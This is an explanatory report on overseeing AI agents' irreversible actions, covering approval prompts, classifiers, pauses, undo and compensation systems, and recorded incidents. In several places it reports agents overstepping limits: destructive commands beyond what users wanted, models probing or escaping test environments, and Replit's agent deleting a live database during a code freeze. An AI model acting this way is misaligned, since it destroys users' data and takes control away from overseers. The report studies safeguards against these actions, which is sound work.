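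Wang and colleagues point out that stopping an agent can keep it safe but prevent it from finishing the task. If an agent obeys its overseer and stops before freeing any space, the database still fills up at 4 p.m.

The smaller step avoids much of this dilemma. For example, if GitLab's placeholder file takes up 10 gigabytes, deleting it moves the deadline from 4 to 6 p.m., and someone can recreate it later. The harness could also move old text logs to another machine or suspend an export job that is writing most of the new data. These steps give a person time to look at the volume, but deleting the placeholder works only once. Someone also has to choose the steps beforehand, because a command the agent makes up at the deadline would need review too.

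### Emergency overrides

Many organizations have a "break-glass" procedure that lets a named person bypass the usual approvals in an emergency. Typically the person gets extra permissions for a short time, the system records every command, and colleagues review the record afterwards.

In an emergency, each minute of delay costs more, but an irreversible command can do just as much harm. At $15,000 a minute, the limit on holding the command in the earlier example is 32 seconds. That is too short for an approval queue but long enough for an automatic test of whether the volume is still unused, which takes about a second. An override should skip the approval queue but still run the test.

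The exception is when the check is causing the outage. During the AWS outage, an automatic system kept testing whether the machines that distribute network traffic were healthy. Healthy machines often failed the tests because the network settings of new servers hadn't reached them yet, and the system took those machines out of service. Engineers began work on the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 they switched off the automatic removal of capacity, which ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., once the servers had recovered, so the override did not become the normal way of working.

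AWS's support website had an automatic override to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. During an outage, the system returned invalid answers instead, so the override didn't help and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A harness that lets commands through when its checker is offline would have the same weakness if the checker stayed online but flagged everything.

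### Does "stop" stop a command that is already on its way?

Pauses, refusals and time limits all depend on the agent doing nothing in the meantime. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks to see whether anything still takes effect after an overseer has paused, rejected or cancelled a run. It is a companion to Khan's study of what happens when an agent resumes, and again used fixed programs in place of a language model.

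Agents often request several actions at once. An agent might ask to delete a volume, which requires approval, and to email customers about the maintenance in the same step. Five of the six frameworks paused the action that needed approval and carried out the other during the pause. If the overseer then rejected the deletion, the customers would already have the email. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no pause to test.

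Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. The same-step actions finished before the framework returned control, so even a faster reviewer could not have stopped them. The harness can avoid the problem by putting any command that needs approval in a step of its own.

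It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. On ten tasks written to invite it, GPT-4o requested such a combination in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. When live models drove the frameworks, an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model had requested the combination. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. These models are well behind the current ones, which may combine actions more or less often.

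Cancelling a run was no more reliable. In all five Python frameworks, a tool that was running in a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Time limits varied:

- In LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, which have no time limit of their own for a run, an action could still take effect after the surrounding program had reported a timeout.
- CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action had finished, well past the deadline.
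- OpenAI's Agents SDK refused to set a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt.

OpenAI's solution is inconvenient for programmers, but it doesn't mislead them. A false report of a timeout could make things worse on the nearly full server. Compressing old logs temporarily takes up extra space, so if the harness reports that the job has timed out and the agent starts a second one while the first is still running, the two may fill the disk.

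Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every outside action has to pass through. It holds a run's actions while an approval is pending, discards rejected ones and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. In an outage costing $15,000 a minute, that delay would cost about 25 cents per change.

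The protection depends on every action going through the gate. Khan can enforce this for network traffic with the operating system's help, but a shell command that deletes local files doesn't use the network, so the harness would have to submit it to the gate before starting it. SoundGate also can't recall an action once the tool can no longer withdraw it. Ending a local program, for instance, doesn't cancel a deletion request that a cloud provider has already accepted.

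Stopping a longer command partway may still prevent some of the damage. Khan ran the same task twice on Temporal, an engine for long-running programs, once with regular progress reports and once without. The version with reports received the cancellation and stopped before taking effect, while the other went ahead. A script that deletes 10,000 files could work in batches of 100 and check for a stop signal after each, so that an objection halfway through would save nearly 5,000 files.

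## Who decides on a held command, and how closely do they look?

Holding a command does no good if the reviewer approves it without reading it. In current coding agents, the reviewer may be the user, a list of rules or a second model.

### What happens to a proposed command

Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes permission modes that differ in what the agent may do without review:

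| Mode | Runs without review | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The user, one prompt at a time |
| Accept edits | Also file edits, and commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the project's directory | The user |
| Auto | Reading, and file edits inside the project's directory | A classifier |
| Don't ask | Reading, and commands on a list that the user has approved | Nobody, so the command doesn't run |
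| Bypass | Nearly everything | The user, for a few extreme commands |

In plan mode, the agent can explore but can't edit the source code until the user approves a written plan. Accept-edits mode is riskier than it sounds, because it lets the agent delete uncommitted files with `rm`.

New Claude Code sessions in a terminal now normally start in auto mode. By default, its classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the deletion of any data store that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The last rule would cover the unused volume on the nearly full database server. Some rules depend on more than the command's text. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

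When a command is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. This amounts to resampling with a limit, followed by deferral, except that the model is told why its first command was blocked.

OpenAI's Codex instead runs commands in a sandbox. According to *Agent approvals & security*, commands normally run without review as long as they write only to the project's directory and don't use the network. To go beyond these limits, the agent needs approval from the user or, if the user prefers, from a reviewer model. If the reviewer model fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Claude Code also doesn't run the action when a check added by the customer exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default.

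A program that runs Claude Code in the background can defer a single command when an answer may take hours. The session ends with the command still pending, and the program asks whoever should decide, then resumes the session once it has an answer. Anthropic sets no time limit on the wait, though by default Claude Code deletes the stored session after 30 days. The customer's check runs again when the session resumes, so it can test whether the server has changed in the meantime. If the model requests several actions at once, Claude Code ignores the deferral and falls back on its normal permission rules. Pydantic's framework for building agents offers a similar arrangement, in which a new run starts from the old conversation plus the answers.

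### How much oversight do agents get?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) was published when manual approval was still the default. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message) from the service that connects customers' software to Anthropic's models. Claude labelled each call. By its labels, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

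At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls takes about eight irreversible actions. Most are probably intended, like Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. The true share could be higher or lower, because Claude judged each call from the conversation around it, didn't see the whole session, and couldn't check whether a backup existed. Some calls probably came from tests in which nothing real happened. The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of it is software engineering, so an agent that maintains servers may well have a different share.

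The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a human when none was involved. When the researchers checked its labels, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved. Involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give the agent more freedom.

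Data from Claude Code supports the second explanation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

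### Why an interruption can't replace an approval

Watching and stepping in works well when damage builds up gradually or when the agent has misunderstood the task. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong program can stop it after two files instead of 20. But if the agent deletes the volume, the user first sees the command at about the time it takes effect, so interrupting three seconds later is too late to save the data.

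People also interrupt mostly for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent's own stops are closer to approval because it stops before acting, but only 11 per cent of them sought approval or confirmation.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it thinks the ability to intervene is what matters. That is reasonable for most commands, but a person has to be able to intervene before an irreversible one runs, so something has to hold it. Claude Code now cancels a held command if the user interrupts while a customer's check is pending. In older versions, the command could still run.

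### What reviewers miss

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show whether they check the prompts carefully, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the commands were fine. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

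Fatigue explains part of the testers' low catch rate. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, so shorter sessions wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

The result probably understates what a careful owner would catch, because the testers had no data of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. But if real reviewers did about as badly, the catch rate in the earlier break-even example would fall from 80 to 13.6 per cent, and the longest worthwhile wait from eight minutes to about 80 seconds.

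Developers also report approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action this way. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The practice was more common among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among the rest (43 per cent). The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people seldom claim to be more careless than they are.

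Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often including any command that starts Python, which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involve both).

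One of the uninformative prompts was for `python3 setup.py`. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on a single line. People seem to engage more when they have something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands. Neither finding shows that better prompts would make people more careful, since users may reject plans as a matter of taste, and developers who are already careful may be more likely to inspect changes.

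### How accurate is automated approval?

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's two-step classifier. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, the model considers the same evidence again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent.

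On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the two steps missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

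OpenAI's reviewer model has similar error rates. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it stopped 90.3 per cent of constructed cases in which an agent overstepped, including irreversible operations. It approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved in real sessions. The 0.9 per cent it did not approve aren't all false alarms, because users approve requests so readily.

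In one illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewer model checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts. But running in the sandbox doesn't make an action reversible. An agent can still overwrite an uncommitted file in the project's directory without review.

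These models do much worse when the command's text doesn't show the harm. The command `make clean` removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran an agent on 682 tasks in which the obvious way of doing what the user asked could cause harm. Without any approval step, 19.7 per cent of tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judge by text, including Claude Code's auto mode, reduced this to between 14.8 and 18.8 per cent. Their own system, which first runs the command in a copy of the workspace and shows the reviewing model what changed, reduced it to 6.7 per cent.

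In a second set of tasks, each harmful script was paired with a harmless one that had the same name and the same request. The reviewing model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless scripts without the report of effects and 1 per cent with it. The median review took 3.2 seconds, and the trial run added about half a second for an allowed command, which is short enough to accept even during an outage costing $15,000 a minute. However, a trial run can't safely include a request to delete a cloud volume, because the provider would carry it out.

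Automated blocking can also end a task. After models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced a classifier for the company's own evaluations. It flags unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. It stops a flagged action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic can do this because nobody needs an evaluation task to finish, but ending a task halfway on a live server could prolong an outage.

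### Should people see only the irreversible commands?

If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, sending just those to a person would replace 1,000 prompts with about eight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often. In its model of fatigue, a person reads carefully when a checker asks about five actions a day, but approves out of habit when it asks about 500. This result doesn't come from an experiment on people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. Selective prompting is also roughly what developers want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

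The saving depends on correct labels, which are hard to assign from a command's text. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands, of which 800 are irreversible, and 16 of those 800 are harmful. A labelling system recognizes 90 per cent of irreversible commands and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The person then gets 5,680 prompts, most of them for reversible commands, and one or two of the 16 harmful commands run without anyone seeing them. How many the person stops depends much more on how well they review:

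| Arrangement | Prompts to a person | Harmful irreversible commands stopped, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything and catches 5% | 100,000 | 1 |
| A person reviews those labelled irreversible and catches 17% | 5,680 | 2 |
| A person reviews those labelled irreversible and catches 80% | 5,680 | 12 |
| A classifier reviews everything and catches 83 to 89% | Few | 13 or 14 |

The classifier would also block about 400 harmless commands, though in most cases the agent would only have to try again. Its catch rates were measured on commands whose danger was fairly easy to see, so the last row is optimistic for scripts.

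Anthropic's experiment gives little support for having a person review the commands that the classifier lets through. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, the testers had stopped six. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier alone. A human reviewer adds little if they have no more information than the classifier and check the commands less closely.

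Because the owner of a volume knows more about it, sending irreversible commands to a person for review makes most sense when the question goes to the owner, along with the date of the last write and the location of any backup. Current products usually ask whoever started the session, who may know nothing about the volume.

Despite the testers' results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is defensible if the reviewer knows the system and what the command would do. But the experiment tested people clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar environment, so it doesn't show how often the owner of a database would catch a command that deletes it.

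## Can a live system be given an undo, or hold effects back until they are checked?

A reviewer's mistakes matter less if someone can undo a command after it runs, or if its effects haven't left the machine yet. Computer scientists worked on both ideas long before AI agents existed, mostly to help programs survive crashes.

A crashed program can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, but restarting doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. If a cash machine pays out $100, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawal, the customer has the money but the machine has no record of paying it.

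This is the output commit problem, which the survey traces to work by Strom and Yemini in 1985. The solution is to delay the output until the system is certain to recover the state that produced it, for example by first writing the withdrawal to a disk that survives crashes. An overseer also has to delay the output until someone has checked the decision, because a record of the withdrawal doesn't help if the machine paid the wrong person. Waiting for that check can take minutes instead of milliseconds.

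Rolling back one machine can also force others to roll back. If a machine returns to a state from before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too, or it will hold a message that nobody sent. This can spread until every machine is back at its starting state, which the survey calls the domino effect. Outside companies, such as the online shop's payment provider, won't roll back to match.

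### Rewind, repair and replay

A restore also erases other people's work, such as the shop's latest orders. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a mail server they built that can recover such work. A proxy program between the users and the server logs the users' requests, and the storage system takes regular snapshots. If an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server loses mail, the administrator can restore a snapshot from before the mistake, fix the filter and replay the logged requests. Mail that arrived after the snapshot then passes through the corrected filter.

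The log records what users asked for, because replaying the server's changes would bring the damage back. Each message also needs a permanent identifier, because the numbering may be different after the repair and a request to delete message 12 could delete the wrong one.

Replay can change or remove things people have already seen. For example, the corrected filter might remove a message that somebody has read. The system compares the output of each replayed request with the original, and if something the user saw has changed or disappeared, it leaves an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user deleted a message whose contents have now changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

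Requests that originally failed are harder to replay. A user who tried to create a folder with an illegal name saw an error message and probably chose another name. Creating a folder with the original name during the replay would make no sense, even if the repaired server allows that name. The system therefore doesn't replay a request if the user learned of its failure immediately.

Mail delivery allows more time because the sender isn't waiting for an answer. When delivery fails, the server immediately notifies the sender of the failure and says that it will try again, but it delays the final failure notice, typically for four hours. During that time, an administrator can correct the settings and deliver the mail. Once the final notice has gone out, the system won't deliver the message during a replay, because it can't detect what the sender did in response.

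This design would suit an agent that looks after a server for other people. Rewinding removes the effects of the agent's commands on the disk, and the replay restores the customers' orders. The design depends on users reaching the service through a narrow, well-defined interface. Brown and Patterson covered the common mail functions with 13 kinds of request, and the mail-specific half of the code took about two person-months. A shop would need its own version, which would also have to avoid charging every card again during the replay. The service has to stop while the disk is rewound, so the method is suited to repairing serious damage rather than undoing one doubtful command.

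### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

A narrower approach is to undo only what the agent has changed. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs a batch of at most 20 commands, after which STRATUS calculates how bad things are:

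severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. If the severity is no higher than before the batch, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes all of them, and the repair agent can try something else.

In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15. The agent stops the running copies of a service, installs a new version that turns out to be faulty, and starts three copies of it. Severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, STRATUS restores the earlier state, and severity returns to 15. In a similar update with a working version, severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the update. An overseer who stopped the agent as soon as severity rose would have interrupted this successful repair at 22.

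According to the paper, an undone repair leaves no trace in the system's externally visible states, where "externally visible" means visible to the other agents between batches. Customers who tried to order while severity was at 30 may still have seen an error page and left, which the undo doesn't reverse.

The score also misses some of the worst mistakes. On the nearly full database server, deleting the unused volume would clear the disk alert and lower the severity, even if the volume held the only copy of a customer's data. To prevent such mistakes, STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo, and its tools convert some destructive actions into recoverable ones. When the agent asks to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume.

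The guarantee that severity never ends up higher than it started rests on three assumptions:

- **The undo is exact.** Kubernetes keeps a description of the state that each object should be in. STRATUS saves the old description before each change and restores the saved descriptions in reverse order, and Kubernetes then adjusts the system to match. This doesn't cover a database's contents or a request to an outside company. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that a perfect undo for every change remains difficult, and that their rules may miss some destructive actions.
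- **Only one agent makes changes at a time.** STRATUS enforces this among its own agents, but it has no control over colleagues, whose changes the undo could erase.
- **The batch is short.** The limit of 20 commands restricts how long one agent can keep the others from making changes.

On the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, STRATUS solved nine and the best earlier agent solved six. On ITBench, it solved 50 per cent of 18 problems, compared with 9.2 per cent for the benchmark's own agent. In eight of the ITBench problems, however, the artificial fault disappeared when the failing component restarted, so STRATUS could succeed just by restarting components one by one.

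A test with the undo switched off is more useful for judging what the undo contributes:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 1.2 minutes |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 13.5 minutes |

Retrying barely helped when each attempt started with the damage left by the last one. With only 13 problems, the exact numbers mean little, but a difference between three and nine is hard to attribute to luck alone. Because of the retries, STRATUS took almost ten minutes longer than the best earlier agent, which would add about $9,800 to an outage that costs $1,000 a minute.

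These results come from GPT-4o, and current models probably have less to gain because their first attempts fail less often. In InfraBench, having three attempts instead of one helped Fable 5 only slightly. But those attempts were independent, whereas an agent that has seen its first repair fail may learn from it.

### Offsetting what cannot be undone

Neither of these systems can undo a flight booking. The airline has to cancel it, and the agent has to ask. Database researchers faced a similar problem with long transactions, which can keep other users waiting for hours. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step *T* with a compensating step *C*. If the first two steps succeed and the third fails, the system runs

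*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

For a trip, this could mean booking a flight and a hotel, failing to get a car, then cancelling the hotel and then the flight. Nobody has to lock the airline's records while the agent looks for a car, but other people can see the bookings and act on them before the saga has finished.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the programmer can't know them in advance as in an ordinary saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore logs every tool call as it happens. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then tries an alternative suggested by a language model. If that fails too, RAC goes through the log in reverse order, compensates for each completed action, and reports to the agent what it has undone. The developer or the tool's own description can specify how to compensate for each action; otherwise,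 RAC relies on a language model's guess.

One test asked agents to book flights for three people, with the third booking set up to fail every time. The correct response was to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent never did, even when its prompt explained how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but the failures show that keeping a log doesn't guarantee a clean recovery.

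A system can also compensate far more than it needs to. SagaLLM, an earlier system, plans the whole task in advance and makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. In a test where a machine had broken down permanently and the usual limits were removed, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. On a live system, each of those could be another email or cancelled order. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the original might have behaved differently.

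RAC's most worrying assumption is that a tool has no side effects if RAC finds no compensation for it. Without this assumption, an agent that printed a line of text would get an error because there is no "unprint" command. The assumption is sensible for printing, but it would also let the rollback skip a deleted volume as if there were nothing to undo. STRATUS instead refuses to run actions it cannot undo, which seems the better default on a production system.

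*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also refuses requests that it can't compensate for. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs, and sends the agent's database requests through a proxy. Before the agent deletes rows from a table, the proxy copies them. The proxy also records which rows the command affected. Both steps happen in the same database transaction as the deletion. A rollback first reverses the database changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the files and programs. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

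The prototype supports only SQL, the language of most databases. It added 3 per cent to the time for 50 database tasks and about 1 per cent for nine system administration tasks. The delay is small partly because the prototype takes snapshots while the model is working on its next reply.

Planarian also provides a newer comparison of agents with and without an undo, but only in games. Over 100 steps, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't in a Mario game, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the gain came from taking the snapshots, which may have changed the timing of the games. The results support the idea that an undo helps an agent explore, but they provide little evidence about a shop's server, where customers keep buying things while the agent experiments.

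Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. Suppose the agent mistakenly lowers the stock of an item from 10 to 8, and a customer then buys one, leaving 7. Restoring the saved row puts the stock back to 10, although only 9 are left. Adding 2 to the 7 would give the right answer, but a general-purpose proxy can't easily determine that the number is a count and that the change should be reversed by adding.

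Even a correct compensation can leave damage elsewhere. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where the system offsets an effect but a consequence of it survives. If an agent publishes a price of $5 instead of $500, restoring the price doesn't cancel orders customers have already placed.

After a timeout, it can also be unclear whether the action took effect and needs compensating. Two databases can settle this through a shared protocol, but an airline's website usually doesn't offer one. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* lists a few features that would help, such as a compensating action that itself resolves the uncertainty. For example, a cancellation that does nothing when no booking exists would be safe to send whether or not the booking went through.

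### Holding effects back until the end of a task

An effect needs no compensation if it never leaves the system. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's changes until it can check the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

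Cordon runs the agent's commands in a temporary copy of its working directory, where only the agent can read its changes. It holds messages and other outside actions in a queue called the outbox. As the agent works, Cordon records which results each file or message was based on, so it can trace the team message back to the logs. At the end, it checks the file changes and the queue together. If they pass, it applies the changes to the real directory and releases the queued actions; otherwise, it discards both.

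The main test used 45 workflows that each ended in a violation, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An unprotected agent committed all 45 violations. Cordon stopped all 45, while defences that Chen, Dong and colleagues adapted from existing approaches stopped 14 before they took effect, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Chen, Dong and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around the kind of multi-step evidence that Cordon records. The competing defences were imitations of general approaches rather than the actual products. Every workflow contained a violation, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. Agents using Cordon did about as well as unprotected ones on two sets of harmless tasks, so it doesn't block everything, but the test doesn't show how often it would block legitimate work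 in a real company.

Cordon could still reduce the fatigue of approving one command after another. When every approval was granted, the 45 workflows needed an average of one approval each. This added 5.8 seconds to the average task, though a human reviewer would presumably take much longer. The delay comes at a convenient point, after the agent has finished its work but before the real files change. But a longer task gives others more time to change those files.

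This method works poorly on the nearly full database server. Cordon's prototype copies the directory that a command works in. Copying 650 gigabytes at 230 gigabytes an hour would take almost three hours, and the disk has only 20 gigabytes left. Systems such as DeltaBox and Planarian avoid the copying by sharing unchanged data between the snapshot and the live version, but deleting a file then frees no space while the snapshot still refers to its contents.

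Cordon also can't try out a restart of the real database. It can stage file changes, but Guo and colleagues point out that systems of this type don't manage the state of running programs. Restarting a second database on a copy of the files might reveal a faulty setting, but it wouldn't show how the real one would behave with customers connected and the disk filling up.

### When a later step needs the reply

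Queueing works well for an email, because the agent can usually carry on without an answer, but badly for requests whose replies the agent needs. Suppose the agent wants to rent a second volume from a cloud provider and move some old exports to it. The provider normally replies with the new volume's identifier, which the agent needs for its next command. While the request waits in the outbox, there is no volume and no identifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues don't explain what the next step would receive instead.

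The agent could write its next commands with a placeholder, such as "the volume from request 1", and the harness could fill in the real identifier when it releases the request. This is enough if the agent only has to pass the identifier on. But if the provider refuses the request because the account has reached its limit, every later command in the queue is useless. The agent also can't copy the exports to the volume or check that the copies are readable, because the volume doesn't exist yet.

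Inventing a reply would be worse, because an agent that received a made-up "payment accepted" might tell the customer that the order was on its way.

It is often better to release the request early and accept that the task is no longer all or nothing. An overseer can approve the new volume separately, since an unwanted volume costs a few dollars and the agent can delete it. The agent then copies the exports, checks the copies and queues only the deletion of the originals. This order leaves the irreversible step until last, when the agent and the reviewer know the most.

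Some services make this easier by splitting a request in two. For example, a shop can ask a card company to reserve an amount without collecting it. The shop learns whether the card is good, and can release the reservation if the overseer rejects the order. Brown and Patterson's mail server didn't need this split for deliveries, because an informational notice was enough for the sender. It couldn't delay the result of creating a folder, because the user was waiting for it.

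### Previews, and moving files instead of deleting them

Some commands have a dry run, which shows what they would do without doing it. STRATUS instructs its agents to use the one in `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, wherever possible. This can catch a mistyped name or an invalid setting with one extra command. It would probably not catch the faulty software version in the earlier example, because the request to install it is valid and the fault appears only when the software runs.

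Running the command on a copy reveals more. In one of Cordon's test cases, a cleanup command stayed inside a directory that the agent was allowed to change, so a check of its location found nothing wrong. The trial run listed the files the command would delete, and Cordon rejected the command because the list was too long. In another case, a routine-looking helper script turned out to write to a file that controls remote logins. The trial runs in *Shall We Approve?* exposed hidden effects in the same way.

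A preview can become outdated before anyone acts on it. Suppose a command deletes all files older than 30 days, and a reviewer approves it after seeing a list of 200 files. If the command runs the next morning, it may delete 215, including 15 that the reviewer never saw. Cordon avoids this by applying the deletions recorded in the trial run instead of running the command again. With an ordinary shell, the harness could save the list and delete only the files on it, after checking that none of them has changed.

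Moving a file instead of deleting it requires no prediction. To free space, the harness has to move the file to another disk, which takes longer than moving it within the same disk. A program that needs the file will still fail, but the owner can reverse the mistake, as with AWS's disabled keys.

### Which responses become usable again

These techniques help with different responses. An undo is mainly useful to an overseer who becomes suspicious too late, while holding effects back gives the overseer more time beforehand:

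| Technique | Response it makes usable | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind, repair and replay | Restoring and rerunning on a system that other people use | A log of their requests |
| STRATUS | Restoring and trying another repair | An exact undo for each change, and no other writers |
| Sagas and RAC | Rerunning after offsetting earlier effects | A compensation for every effect that matters |
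| Planarian | Restoring and rerunning across files and a database | Nobody else changes the same data |
| Cordon | Pausing or deferring a whole task, and resampling without leftovers | No step depends on the reply to a queued request |
| Dry runs and previews | Resampling before anything runs, and shorter pauses | The live system still matches the preview |
| Moving instead of deleting | Deferral to someone who answers late | Space somewhere else |

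The last row matters most for the unused volume on the database server, whose owner won't answer before the disk is full. If the volume holds 100 gigabytes, copying it to another machine at 230 gigabytes an hour takes about 26 minutes. The database writes another two gigabytes in that time. The harness then checks that the copy is readable and that nobody has used the volume since copying began. Deleting the original leaves about 118 gigabytes free, enough for almost 24 hours.

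The owner can now answer the next morning without delaying anything. If the volume contains a customer's database, copying it back takes another 26 minutes, provided someone has found space by then. If it contains old test files, keeping the copy for a week costs about $2. The restart has no such substitute, so an overseer still has to check the free space before that command runs.

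## Would a second draw, a pause or an undo have prevented the losses on record?

Copying a volume before deleting it takes about half an hour, but few of the people who have lost data this way had such a copy available. Three well-known losses involve an AI agent, and a fourth may. In a fifth, at the software company Atlassian, people made the mistake without AI.

### A deletion during a code freeze

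In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. According to Fortune, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" at the time was supposed to prevent any change to the production system, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval. The command still ran, so the freeze was probably an instruction to the model rather than a lock on the database.

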